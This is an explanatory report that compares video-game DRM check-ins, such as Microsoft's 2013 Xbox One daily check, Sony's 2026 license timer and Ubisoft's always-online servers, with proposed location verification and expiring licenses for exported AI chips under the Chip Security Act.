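# Always-online copy protection as a precedent for mandatory check-ins by AI chips

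## What a check-in is and what has been proposed for AI chips

Digital rights management (DRM) means technical limits that a seller puts on how a buyer can use software, media or a device. Examples include films that play only in one company's app and inkjet printers that reject cartridges from another region. Many of these limits rely on a check-in, a message that the product must exchange with a server at set intervals after the sale. Sellers of video games, consoles and professional software have used check-ins since about 2010, and there is a long record of what goes wrong with them.

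Researchers, and since May 2025 members of the US Congress, have proposed something similar for AI chips, the specialized processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Some proposals would have an exported chip prove where it is. Others would stop the chip unless it kept receiving permission to run. No published study compares these proposals with DRM at length, so any parallel between the two is an inference from separate evidence about each. The parallel holds better for some chip designs than for others.

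### The steps of a check-in

In a check-in, a product identifies itself with a serial number or, in stronger designs, a secret key held in its root of trust, a part of the hardware that is hard to alter and that checks all other code. The product sends a request to a license server, the computer that answers check-ins. The request contains the product's identity and often a fresh random number, so that nobody can record an answer and replay it later. The server looks up the identity and, if the account is in order, returns a token, which lets the product run until a set time.

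The token carries a digital signature, which the server creates with a private key that it never gives out. The product checks the signature with the matching public key, which doesn't need to be secret because nobody can forge a signature with it. The product then runs until the token expires, and it requests a new one before then.

Software might request a new token every day but keep working for thirty days after the last successful request. Those thirty days are its grace period, which keeps customers from noticing a short server failure. An always-online product needs a continuous connection during use and may have no grace period. One-time activation is the mildest form and requires a single check after purchase. A lockout happens when a check-in fails and a legitimate customer loses the use of the product. A crack is a change or imitation that lets the product run without a valid license,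 either by removing the check from the code or by using a fake server that returns the expected responses.

Two design choices matter more than the interval between check-ins. The first is what happens when a check-in fails. A disabling check stops or slows the product, while a reporting check only alerts the seller or a regulator that something may be wrong. If the license server went down for two days, a disabling check with a one-day grace period would leave every customer idle on the second day. With a reporting check, customers would keep working, but the seller or regulator would have to sort through many false alarms. A thief who defeats or ignores a reporting check still has a working product, and the check achieves something only if a person acts on the alarm.

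The other choice is who runs the license server. If the seller runs it, every customer depends on the seller's uptime, on its staying in business, and on its willingness (or legal freedom) to keep serving that customer. A large firm may instead run the server in its own building, load it with a signed license file from the seller, and have its machines check in there. An outage at the seller then does no immediate harm, but the seller gives up some control because the customer holds the machine that does the checking.

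### Why chips would check in at all

Chip check-ins are proposed as a response to smuggling. US rules require exporters of advanced AI chips to obtain a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), as the Congressional Budget Office explains in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The license governs the sale. Once a chip has left the country, officials have no reliable way to learn where it ends up, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

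Few people now dispute that AI chips are being diverted. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that in March 2026 US prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. He also maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

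Smuggling is only part of the complaint. At the same hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also spoke of intermediaries in third countries and of Chinese developers who use American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A location check would do little about remote use, because a chip in a Malaysian data center may be exactly where its export license allows, whoever rents time on it.

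### Timing a chip's reply

The simplest proposal is location verification, which means any method of confirming that a chip is where its owner claims. An IAPS paper favors timing the chip's messages, a method usually called ping-based or delay-based verification, over satellite positioning. Satellite positioning can place a device within about 3 meters, but the paper notes that someone can fake GPS signals for about $200 and that data centers often have no clear view of the sky.

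A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that chip and no other, and notes how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so the time puts a ceiling on the distance:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × signal speed

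Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds on each leg, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away. It is probably much closer, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. With several landmarks, the verifier can draw a circle around each and see where the circles overlap. IAPS estimates that such methods are precise to between 10 km and 1,000 km, which is often enough to tell one country from another but too coarse to find a building.

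A landmark in Tokyo could time the replies of a chip whose owner has declared it to be in Japan. A reply over fiber within 10 milliseconds would put the chip within about 1,000 km of Tokyo, a circle that stops just short of China's north-eastern corner. It would rule out Shanghai, which is about 1,760 km away, because a reply from there would take at least about 17.6 milliseconds.

A fast reply proves that the chip is near, because no signal can travel faster than light, but a slow reply proves very little. The chip may be nearby on a bad connection, or its owner may have added delay. IAPS makes a similar point about a chip whose reply time suddenly changes. The owner may have moved it, or the data center may have changed its network provider, so the change is only a reason for the regulator to look into the case.

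The method can still be cheated. IAPS warns about dark fiber, private cable without the congestion and detours of the public internet, over which a distant chip can answer faster than a verifier expects. This can mislead any method that converts delay into distance by assuming typical internet speeds. Signals in dark fiber still cannot exceed 200 km per millisecond, but a radio link could, because radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond. The 10-millisecond circle would then grow to about 1,500 km and include part of north-eastern China. The method also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip, because anyone who extracts it can have a small computer next to the landmark answer instead. IAPS accepts that moderately and highly advanced adversaries could manipulate the results, but still expects the method to deter most smugglers.

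IAPS estimates that a software-only version would also be cheap, at less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, although someone must place and secure the landmarks. IAPS recommends pairing the pings with a central registry of chips and their owners. The registry matters most for chips that never respond to pings. If a smuggler keeps a chip off the internet, there is no reply to time, but investigators can still find the name of the company that bought it in the registry.

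The same ping could be used to disable a chip or only to report on it, depending on what response a regulator or chip designer attaches to it. The responses IAPS lists include investigation, limiting some of the chip's capabilities until the owner explains, and "region locking", which would shut the chip down when nobody can verify its location. IAPS gives printer cartridges as an example of region locking. Because a slow reply proves so little, region locking would create a real risk of locking out honest owners with poor connections.

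### Licenses that run out

The second family of proposals, offline licensing, is much closer to a software subscription. A chip stops or slows unless it receives a fresh signed license, which can reach it without an internet connection. IAPS notes that Aarne and colleagues discussed "operating licenses" for chips in 2024. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives one of the more detailed designs.

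Petrie's design keeps a chip off by default and requires regular permission for it to stay on, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in an unknown place, behind shielding and with no network connection. Small circuits called security blocks enforce this, each working independently. When the chip powers on, a block's usage allowance is zero. The block generates a random number for one-time use (a nonce) and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever has the authority to approve use. The authorizer signs a license for that number. The block verifies the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has built into the circuit, then raises its allowance by a fixed amount. Every operation the block permits lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its share of the work, which might be routing data or adding numbers, and the chip's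 results become useless.

The random number prevents anyone from using a license twice. The public key leaves no secret on the chip for an attacker to extract, which removes a weakness of the ping method. Because the license is small, it can be sent by satellite link or carried into the building on a storage device. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that there is time to find another route if the network fails.

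In the design as Petrie describes it, the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip powers on, and the block then requires a license that matches a new random number. A data center that restarted its machines during a network outage would lose whatever time it had left. Petrie does not discuss this case. An operator could plan for it, but restarts and network failures tend to happen together.

Most copy protection runs its check in a few places, so an attacker needs to defeat only those. Petrie would repeat the check in thousands of blocks on each chip, close to the circuits they control, so that an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, about 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 processor. A single design flaw could open every identical block, so Petrie also recommends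 several independent designs on each chip. The aim is to stop a well-funded group from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. A more ambitious goal is to withstand a state that has physical possession of the chips.

These measures protect the chip better than they protect the licensing authority. Anyone who stole the signing keys could license any chip they opened, and anyone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable all the chips that depended on them. Petrie proposes keeping backups in different places and requiring several parties to cooperate to sign. The paper leaves open who those parties should be, but mentions national regulators and groups of countries under an agreement. That choice would presumably matter more to a foreign buyer than the chip's technical details. Petrie also concedes that faulty blocks could stop legitimate use, and that operators who keep data centers cut off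 from outside networks may object to chips that send out data, even the roughly 10 kilobytes that the random numbers need. The proposal is still only a design, and new hardware takes years to reach the market. An earlier proposal by Petrie and coauthors would use the security hardware already in chips, which would be quicker to deploy but easier to attack.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has taken up a milder idea than Petrie's. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on May 15, 2025 with three other Republicans and four Democrats (US Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Its main provision would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that go abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip.

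*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a proposed addition to the House's annual defense bill, includes among its mechanisms ping-based location verification, periodic on-site audits at the buyer's premises, and periodic attestations. In an attestation, a US-headquartered company, or another entity that the Secretary considers reliable, confirms that it can account for all the chips. The Secretary may set different requirements for different regions and companies. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) reads the committee's version to mean that any one mechanism would satisfy the law and that the Commerce Department would choose which. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, so a smuggler with notice could move the evidence before the auditors arrive. The wording does leave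 that gap, though the department could close it in its regulations.

The final rule may require companies to inform BIS when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is still in legitimate hands, once they have had a reasonable time to verify or repair it. In DRM terms, this is a reporting check with a grace period. The amendment also says that nothing in it "may be construed to direct" the Secretary to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch (which turns the chip off) or geofencing (which stops it from working outside a set area). It does not order physical changes to hardware for location checks, and it excludes chips in the United States and chips that their makers do not design or market for AI data centers.

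The bill neither orders nor forbids a kill switch, and a neighboring clause preserves the department's other powers under export law. Within two years of enactment, and annually for three years after that, the Secretary must study possible enhancements, and may then make them compulsory. The drafting history suggests caution, however. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a working draft from July 2025 that shows old and new wording together, lists "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips among the subjects for study, but the June 2026 text does not. The July 2025 draft also shows the deadline for the first requirements moving from 180 days after enactment to one year, where it has stayed.

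Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether the tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia representatives had privately assured him the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports on the interview and notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. On November 30, Nvidia partly settled the question by announcing that it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to adopt its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence.

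The cost to the government would be small. The Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need ten more employees and $12 million through 2031. They would write the regulations, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports to Congress. Ten employees seems too few if every ambiguous ping or missing chip also needs an investigator.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, but accounts of the vote conflict. Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote that afternoon, which would leave no tally. Huizenga's press release, *UNANIMOUS*, gives the result as 42–0. The committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), gives no count. The bill's action history, as reproduced in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, lists a vote "by the Yeas and Nays: 42 - 0", which means a roll call. The action history deserves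 the most weight. Committees sometimes hold a voice vote first and a roll call later the same day, which may explain the difference.

Lawmakers then tried to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-November the act was one of at least four chip-export bills that lawmakers were pressing their colleagues to pass, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On December 3 Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, agreed to attach three of them to the defense bill, including the Chip Security Act, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The article also quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country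 it goes to". As of December 4 congressional leaders had not released the final package, so the act was not yet law and its wording could still change.

Petrie's licenses therefore closely resemble DRM, with the same cycle of request, signed permission, expiry and renewal, and a lockout if the cycle breaks. The Chip Security Act resembles DRM less, because a company could comply by letting an inspector count its chips from time to time, without the chips sending any messages.

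## Console games: Microsoft's 24-hour check in 2013 and Sony's one-time check in 2026

In 2013 Microsoft planned to sell a game console, the Xbox One, that would stop playing games unless it contacted Microsoft's servers every day. Microsoft withdrew the plan after two weeks of complaints, five months before the console went on sale. The sales figures only weakly support the usual conclusion that customers will not accept check-ins, and the milder, one-time check that Sony added to its rival PlayStation consoles in 2026 makes that conclusion less certain.

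### What the daily check was for

On June 6, 2013, Microsoft published a rule that let owners play offline for up to 24 hours on their main console, or for one hour on another console where they had logged in to reach their own games (Microsoft 2013). After that, no game would run until the console reconnected, though live television and Blu-ray and DVD films would still play. The rule was a disabling check with a one-day grace period, and it covered every game, including single-player games.

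The check would look for updates and show whether the customer had bought new games or had "resold, traded in, or given your game to a friend". On earlier consoles a game ran only with its disc in the tray, so anyone who sold the disc could no longer play. The Xbox One would copy each game to its hard drive and then run it without the disc. In *Microsoft Xbox* (Gaudiosi, 2013), Michael Pachter, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, said that Microsoft therefore had to make sure nobody copied one game to several consoles. Without a check, a customer could install a game, sell the disc and go on playing. A daily check would limit this to one day at most, even if the seller disconnected the console from the internet.

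The server also let publishers restrict the resale and gifting of games. Under the rules in Microsoft's *How Games Licensing Works on Xbox One* (2013), each publisher would decide whether customers could trade in its discs, and could charge retailers a fee for the transfer. If the publisher allowed it, a customer could give a game away once, to someone who had been on their friends list for at least 30 days. Nobody could lend or rent games at launch. In return, up to ten family members could play from one shared library on any Xbox One.

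Microsoft wanted to know whether a product had changed hands, as do the sponsors of chip check-ins. People can copy a game, so Microsoft needed to switch off the seller's copy, and it would presumably have learned of the sale from the shop that handled it. But a chip can be in only one place, and regulators worry about its new holder, who has every reason not to report the transfer. A chip check-in would therefore have to detect the transfer without a report, from the chip's location or its failure to check in.

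### Two weeks in June

Rumors had started by April 4, 2013, when a game website reported that the next Xbox would need a permanent connection, according to the business-school case study *Xbox One* (Roese and Meagher, 2014). Customers already distrusted the idea because the city-building game SimCity had launched that year with an always-online requirement and failed badly. When Microsoft unveiled the console on May 21, its executive Phil Harrison told Kotaku that the check would happen once a day. Microsoft then declined to confirm the interval until June 6 (GameSpot, *Microsoft confirms required 24-hour check-in for Xbox One*, 2013).

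Sony was preparing to launch its own console, the PlayStation 4, in the same season. At E3, the games industry's trade show in Los Angeles, the head of its American console business, Jack Tretton, promised that owners could sell, lend or keep their discs, and that the console would keep working even if it had not "authenticated within 24 hours". Kotaku reported that the audience cheered, though Tretton did not mention that Sony would start charging for online multiplayer games. Sony also released a short video on how to share a PlayStation 4 game, in which one executive hands the box to another.

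Don Mattrick, who ran Microsoft's Xbox business, made things worse in interviews. He said Microsoft already had a product for people who could not get online: "it's called Xbox 360", the previous console. His example was a sailor on a nuclear submarine, according to Engadget's *Xbox chief* (2013). Consumerist reported that the remark annoyed some people in the military. Mattrick also complained that critics were imagining outcomes worse than real life, saying that the average connection works most of the day (MCV's *We have a product for people* has the fuller quotation).

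Mattrick had a point, since a console that connects only once a day does not need a good connection. But his argument did not account for customers with no connection at all or for failures on Microsoft's side. An outage like the one that shut down Sony's PlayStation Network for weeks in 2011 would have locked every Xbox One game by the second day.

On June 19, Mattrick announced in Microsoft's *Your Feedback Matters* that the company had dropped the 24-hour check and every limit on trading in, lending, reselling, giving away or renting discs. Games from any region would also work on any Xbox One.

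When Microsoft dropped the daily check, customers also lost features. They would again have to keep the disc in the tray, the shared family library disappeared, and nobody could share or resell a downloaded game. The check had made those conveniences possible, because a server that records who owns a game can let the owner play it anywhere. Microsoft still required a new console to connect once during setup, after which the owner could play discs forever without connecting again. The console's hardware resisted hackers for years, so dropping the daily check did not leave it open to piracy.

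The reversal benefited the retailer GameStop as well as consumers, and GameStop welcomed it at once. Gaudiosi reported that the company had taken in more than $1 billion from used games the year before.

### What the sales figures can show

The PlayStation 4 outsold the Xbox One by about two to one. Fortune (2016) reported an estimate by the game publisher Electronic Arts that 55 million current-generation consoles had been sold by the end of 2015, just under 36 million of them by Sony. That leaves at most about 19 million for the Xbox One. Microsoft had stopped publishing its own figures, but years later it told Brazil's competition regulator that Sony had sold more than twice as many consoles. Since Sony's total was 117.2 million, Windows Central's *Microsoft says PS4 sales were more than double of the Xbox One* puts the Xbox One below 58.6 million. The research firm Ampere Analysis had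 estimated 51 million in 2020, according to GameLuster's *Court Documents Confirm Xbox One Sold Less Than Half PS4 Numbers*.

Microsoft withdrew the daily check before the console launched, so these totals don't measure the effect of living with it. There is no record of how owners would have behaved once they had the console at home and the check ran unnoticed on most evenings.

The Xbox One also cost $500, compared with $400 for the PlayStation 4, and its price included the Kinect, a camera that some buyers did not want. Jeremy Miller of the research firm DFC Intelligence gave the price gap as one reason the reversal would not fully restore Microsoft's position. Another analyst, Billy Pidgeon, thought anger about the check would hardly have changed sales at launch but could have slowed them during 2014 if Microsoft had ignored it.

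Gaudiosi also relayed a report that the PlayStation 4 was selling twice as fast as the Xbox One on Amazon just after E3, while the rule was still in force. This is thin evidence because it covers one shop over a few days. Still, the ratio was about the same two years later and over the consoles' whole lives. If the check had been driving buyers away, removing it should have narrowed the gap. Either the damage to Microsoft's reputation outlasted the rule or price and other differences mattered more, but the sales totals are not enough to determine which.

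Microsoft dropped its 24-hour check 13 days after announcing it. The episode shows that a company may give up a check-in if it announces the requirement before customers have bought the product and a rival offers a similar product without one.

### Sony's 30-day timer

In late March 2026, some PlayStation owners noticed that their newly bought downloads had an expiry date. A license page on the PlayStation 4 showed a start date, an end date 30 days later and the time remaining. Discs and older purchases were unaffected. Few people paid attention until Friday, April 24, when Lance McDonald, a well-known game modder, wrote that every new digital game now needed an online check every 30 days and that owners who missed one would lose their license. Wccftech's *PlayStation Seemingly Brings Back the DRM Policy Sony Mocked Xbox For* quotes the post and a reply from a PlayStation support assistant,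 who said the timer was not a bug.

Other support replies contradicted that one, and Push Square (2026), which kept a running log of the affair, warned that some of the support "agents" were chatbots. Push Square at first guessed that Sony had made a mistake. Does It Play, a group that tests whether games run offline, said an anonymous insider had called the timer an accident.

The YouTuber Spawn Wave tested four games on a PlayStation 5 Pro: two downloads bought that day, a download about a month old, and a game on disc. All four ran offline at first. Spawn Wave then removed the battery that keeps the console's clock running, so the console could no longer tell the date. The two new downloads refused to start, with a message that the console could not reach the server to verify the license. The older download and the disc game still ran. Everything worked again once the console was back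 online.

A forum user called Andshrew came closer to the explanation by comparing two purchases. The first had started with a 30-day license, but 16 days later the console had replaced it with a permanent one. The second, bought on April 27, still had only the temporary license, according to Wccftech's *Sony's Controversial PlayStation DRM May Not Be What It Seemed* (2026). Sony allows refunds for 14 days, so the timer looked like a defense against people who bought a game, got a refund and kept playing offline.

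After almost five days of silence, Sony told journalists that players needed one online check after buying a game and no further check-ins. Game File's *Sony clarifies recent PlayStation DRM update* found this consistent with Andshrew's results, but Sony did not say why it had introduced the timer, and the refund theory remains unconfirmed. Sony also did not say whether the check could take place on the day of purchase. If Andshrew was right that it could not, a customer who downloaded a game on Monday and moved to a cabin without internet on Wednesday would be locked out a month later, despite having connected once after buying it.

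Sony's check probably establishes whether the buyer got a refund, and one check is enough because the sale is final once the refund period closes. Microsoft had to keep checking whether a customer still owned a disc, because that could change on any day. Chips are closer to Microsoft's case. A one-time check calmed Sony's customers, but it would give export officials only part of what they want. If done at the buyer's declared data center, it would catch chips that smugglers diverted on the way there but miss those that the buyer resold a year later.

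The battery experiment also matters for chips, because a license that expires on a date is only as reliable as the clock used to check it. A console that has lost its clock must either trust the owner or lock the owner out. Push Square worried that in the distant future, once the battery had died and Sony had closed its servers, paying customers would be left with nothing. Sony had fixed a similar fault in the PlayStation 4 in 2021. Petrie's chip licenses, described earlier, avoid the clock by counting operations, but they depend just as much on somebody being there to sign the next one.

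### Unexplained rules

People were comparing the episode with 2013 within days. Tom's Hardware's *Sony confirms PS4 and PS5 digital games don't require an online check-in* reported that people went back to Sony's old video about sharing games and filled the comments with mockery. The two rules were very different, but for five days customers had no way to know that. Microsoft had published in detail the terms that customers objected to in June 2013, whereas many customers in April 2026 objected to a recurring check that, by Sony's account, did not exist.

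According to Palumbo's *Sony's PlayStation DRM Mess Gets an Official Answer*, the main criticism that still stood after Sony's statement was that Sony had introduced the check without announcing it. Sony may have kept quiet because explaining a defense against refund fraud helps the people who commit it. Regulators who add checks to chips would also have to decide how much to disclose, because a smuggler who knows exactly how a check works can plan around it. The PlayStation case suggests that honest owners will find an unannounced check anyway and assume the worst about it. A regulator could keep some technical details secret and still publish what happens when a check fails, how long the grace period is and who can restore access.

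A 2024 California law requires sellers to state in plain language that "buying" a digital product means buying a license. Four customers sued Sony under this law in June 2026, and Sony replied that it was "not plausible" for them to have believed they owned the games outright (Rogelberg 2026, *Once a champion for physical media, Sony is now telling PlayStation customers*). The case is about ownership in general, not the timer.

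### Complaining and leaving

Sony went further in July 2026, when it announced that new PlayStation games will come out only in digital form from January 2028 (*Physical disc production ending in January 2028 for new games*, 2026). This will end the resale of new titles, which Microsoft had tried only to regulate. Sony will not need a daily check because there will be no discs to resell. The economist Ben Shiller told MPR News (2026) that companies have a "very large profit incentive for shutting down resale markets".

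Customers protested again, but this time Sony did not change its policy. Does It Play asked PlayStation 5 owners to switch off their consoles for seven days at the end of August. VGC's *Fan PS5 boycott over discs seemingly has little impact in US* (2026) reports that the market research firm Circana found "no significant change at all" in the number of American players. The figures cover only the United States, and some fans complained that the week had few new games anyway. But GamesRadar+'s *"No disc, no buy" protest and PlayStation boycott don't bother Sony* reports that Sony then announced 127 million active accounts for September, 7% more than a year earlier and a record for the month.

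A boycott over discs doesn't show how players would respond to check-ins, and people who play on a console they already own may still refuse to buy the next one. Players had also shifted to downloads, which made up 78% of full-game sales on PlayStation in Sony's latest results (Vegvari, 2026, *PlayStation Digital Game Sales Hit 78% as Sony Reports Stronger Earnings*), so most buyers had already chosen to give up resale.

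Customers could switch more easily in 2013 than in 2026. In 2013 neither console had gone on sale yet, so anyone who disliked Microsoft's terms could order Sony's instead. The protesters in 2026 already owned a PlayStation and a collection of games that would not run on a competitor's machine. AI companies that have built their software around one maker's chips are in a similar position. They may object loudly to a check-in and still keep buying, unless another supplier offers a chip that does the same work without one.

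## Always-online games and their server failures, 2010 to 2014

Microsoft withdrew its daily check before it took effect, but some players already faced stricter rules. From 2010, several publishers sold games that needed a connection to a server even for solo play. Over the next three years those servers went down because of attacks, a security breach, planned maintenance and too many customers on launch day.

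### Ubisoft's permanent connection

In January 2010 the French publisher Ubisoft announced that most of its upcoming PC games would need an active internet connection in every mode, including single-player. Williamson's *Ubisoft confirms DRM strategy for PC games* (2010) reprints the company's answers to customers' questions. Players would no longer need the disc after installing a game, could install it on as many computers as they liked, and could continue a saved game on any of them. Ubisoft promised back-up servers, round-the-clock monitoring, and a patch to keep the games working if it ever closed the service. Console versions had no such check.

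At first the games had no grace period for players who went offline. PC Gamer found that advance copies shut down when the connection dropped, according to Shacknews' *Ubisoft's New PC DRM Really Requires Net Access, Ends Game If Disconnected*. In Assassin's Creed II, a single-player adventure, the player also lost all progress since the last checkpoint. Ubisoft's first patch let players resume where they had been cut off, but only once they were back online.

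Assassin's Creed II and the submarine simulator Silent Hunter 5, the first games to use the system, came out on PC in early March. On March 7 attackers flooded Ubisoft's servers with traffic, and customers who tried to start either game got an error. Martin (2010), in *Ubisoft's DRM servers go down, games unplayable*, put the outage at about ten hours. Ubisoft admitted to six and a half and maintained that 95% of players had noticed nothing (reported in Martin's follow-up, *Ubi's DRM servers vulnerable to attacks*). By Ubisoft's account, the errors hit people trying to start a game, while those already playing could carry on. The 95% figure is not very reassuring, because Ubisoft did not define "players" and most people who own a game are not trying to start it on a given Sunday afternoon.

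A second attack followed within days. MCV's *Ubi servers suffer fresh attack* reported that many people presumed the attackers were protesting against the DRM. The Settlers 7, a strategy game on the same system, still had connection problems two weeks after its launch.

Young (2010), in *Experienced Points*, estimates that the protection held for about six weeks. Pirate sites offered cracked copies within days, but Ubisoft said these were incomplete, and it seems to have been right. *Ubisoft's DRM Cracked*, a post by therufus on the technology forum Slashdot, reports that players could start Assassin's Creed II but got stuck partway through. In late April a new crack removed the check entirely, and from then on a server failure stopped only the people who had paid. Young thought a better design could have lasted much longer, because this one relied on an exchange of requests and replies,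 which is fairly easy to study and imitate. Denuvo, a later system, often did last much longer. Petrie's signed chip licenses would block that kind of imitation.

In January 2011 Ubisoft confirmed that it had quietly removed the requirement for a permanent connection from a few games, including Assassin's Creed II. Those games still had to contact a server each time they started, and The Settlers 7 still needed a connection throughout play, according to GameSpot's *Ubisoft relaxes DRM on select titles*.

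Lockouts continued even when games checked in only at start-up. Gaming Trend's *Ubisoft DRM servers shut down PC gamers again* reported that Ubisoft's servers failed without notice on two weekends in a row in January 2012, once for about a day. On February 7, Ubisoft began moving its servers from an outside data center to its own. *Ubisoft Server Migration Will Take Some Of Its Games Offline* (Helgeson, 2012) listed six games that would be completely unplayable that day. Some games that Ubisoft had said would keep working also failed. One was Anno 2070, and PC Gamer's *Ubisoft DRM server downtime locks players out of Anno 2070* reported that the magazine's own copy would not start. People who had just bought Assassin's Creed Revelations could not activate it. Ubisoft expected the move to take about two days, until Thursday morning. It was ordinary maintenance on a date the company chose,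 and Ubisoft had promised back-up servers two years earlier.

In September 2012 Stephanie Perotti, who ran Ubisoft's online games, said the company had required only one-time activation since June 2011. Engadget's *Ubisoft doing away with 'always-on' DRM* (2012) disputed the date, with good reason. Driver: San Francisco came out after June 2011, and some owners could not log in during the server move.

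Perotti was speaking in Rock Paper Shotgun's interview *Ubisoft On DRM, Piracy And PC Games* (2012), in which neither Perotti nor a colleague would call the old system a mistake. Ubisoft had earlier called it a success that had clearly reduced piracy, but in August 2012 its chief executive still put piracy rates at 90 to 95%. Perotti said the figure applied only to some popular games in some territories, and refused to release any data. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell whether the check reduced piracy, even during the weeks before the full crack appeared.

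### The PlayStation Network breach

On April 20, 2011, Sony's PlayStation Network, the online service for its consoles, went down after intruders broke into it. Sony kept it offline for about three weeks. Nobody could play online, but most games still ran for people playing alone, because the PlayStation 3 could start them without the network.

Two downloads published by Capcom were exceptions: Bionic Commando Rearmed 2 and a pack containing Final Fight and Magic Sword. Capcom confirmed in Kotaku's *PlayStation Outage Makes Some Capcom Games Unplayable Offline* that they would not start. Both required the player to log in to the network at every launch. According to VideoGamer's *PSN Bionic Commando 2 uses online check DRM*, play would probably continue if the connection then dropped, which is more lenient than Ubisoft's first design. This helped little over three weeks, because players would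 eventually switch off the console and then be unable to restart the game.

Bionic Commando Rearmed 2 doesn't seem to have needed the check. Giant Bomb noted that the game's only online feature was its leaderboards, and that the Xbox version had no such DRM. Capcom had annoyed buyers of Final Fight by not making the requirement clear, so it put a warning on the store page for Bionic Commando. Buyers could see from the warning that they would need the network, but they couldn't have known it would go down for three weeks.

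Sony compensated everyone who had joined the network before the outage, whether or not they had lost access to single-player games. PlayStation Blog's *Welcome Back Program Available Now* (2011) offered each of them two games for the PlayStation 3 and two for the PSP, Sony's handheld console. A data center operator that lost three weeks of computing would presumably expect compensation closer to its actual losses and want the terms in its contract.

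The PlayStation Network still fails from time to time. An outage in February 2025 had lasted close to 15 hours when Push Square posted an update to *PSN Down as PS5, PS4 Players Can't Log In or Play Online* (2025), and another in July 2026 lasted more than six hours.

### Diablo III

Blizzard Entertainment released the role-playing game Diablo III on May 15, 2012. Its required online connection did more than Ubisoft's, because Blizzard kept players' characters and possessions on its own servers. Blizzard also planned an auction house for trading items for real money, and players could have forged valuable items if the records had been on their own computers. But people who played alone and never meant to trade also had to stay connected.

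More than 8,000 shops opened at midnight or the matching local hour for the launch of *Diablo III*, and too many buyers tried to log in at once. They saw "Error 37", which meant the servers were busy. Blizzard took its American servers down for emergency maintenance, which lasted three hours instead of the expected one. Some buyers waited more than half a day, according to PCR's *Diablo III launch day server woes* (2012). The trouble returned the next night in the Americas and Europe. Blizzard admitted in an apology, reprinted in Reilly's *Blizzard Apologizes For Diablo III Launch Problems* (2012), that it had not prepared enough, despite what it called very aggressive projections of demand. It also postponed the game's auction house.

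Blizzard reported that all its systems were running fairly smoothly by 11:50 p.m. California time on launch day. It later said that European players did not have consistent access until June 2, 18 days after the launch.

South Korean players complained to the country's Fair Trade Commission, which raided Blizzard's Seoul office about two weeks after the launch of Diablo III. According to The Korea Times (2012), the commission was investigating whether Blizzard had sold the game under an unfair contract that denied buyers refunds. Blizzard then offered full refunds in South Korea, where the law guarantees them for faulty goods. GamesIndustry.biz's *South Korean Diablo 3 players offered refund* reports that only players below level 40 qualified and that they had nine days to apply. Blizzard had refused compensation elsewhere.

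In July, websites reported that the commission had also fined Blizzard 8 million won (about $7,000), less than the price of 120 copies. GosuGamers' *Korea fines Blizzard $7,000 for refusing Diablo 3 refunds*, which relied on another website's report, attributes the fine to Blizzard's continued refusal to pay refunds. That seems inconsistent with the refunds offered in June. The article also mentions a German consumer federation's complaint that the game's boxes did not correctly state that it worked only online. A foreign buyer of AI chips would probably also deal with its own courts and regulators, whatever the American seller's contract provided.

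### SimCity

SimCity, which Electronic Arts (EA) released in March 2013, failed in much the same way. Players built cities in shared regions, where neighboring cities traded, and EA's servers stored the cities. Too many people tried to log in at once and had to wait in queues. Amazon briefly stopped selling the downloadable version. EA added servers and gave buyers a free game.

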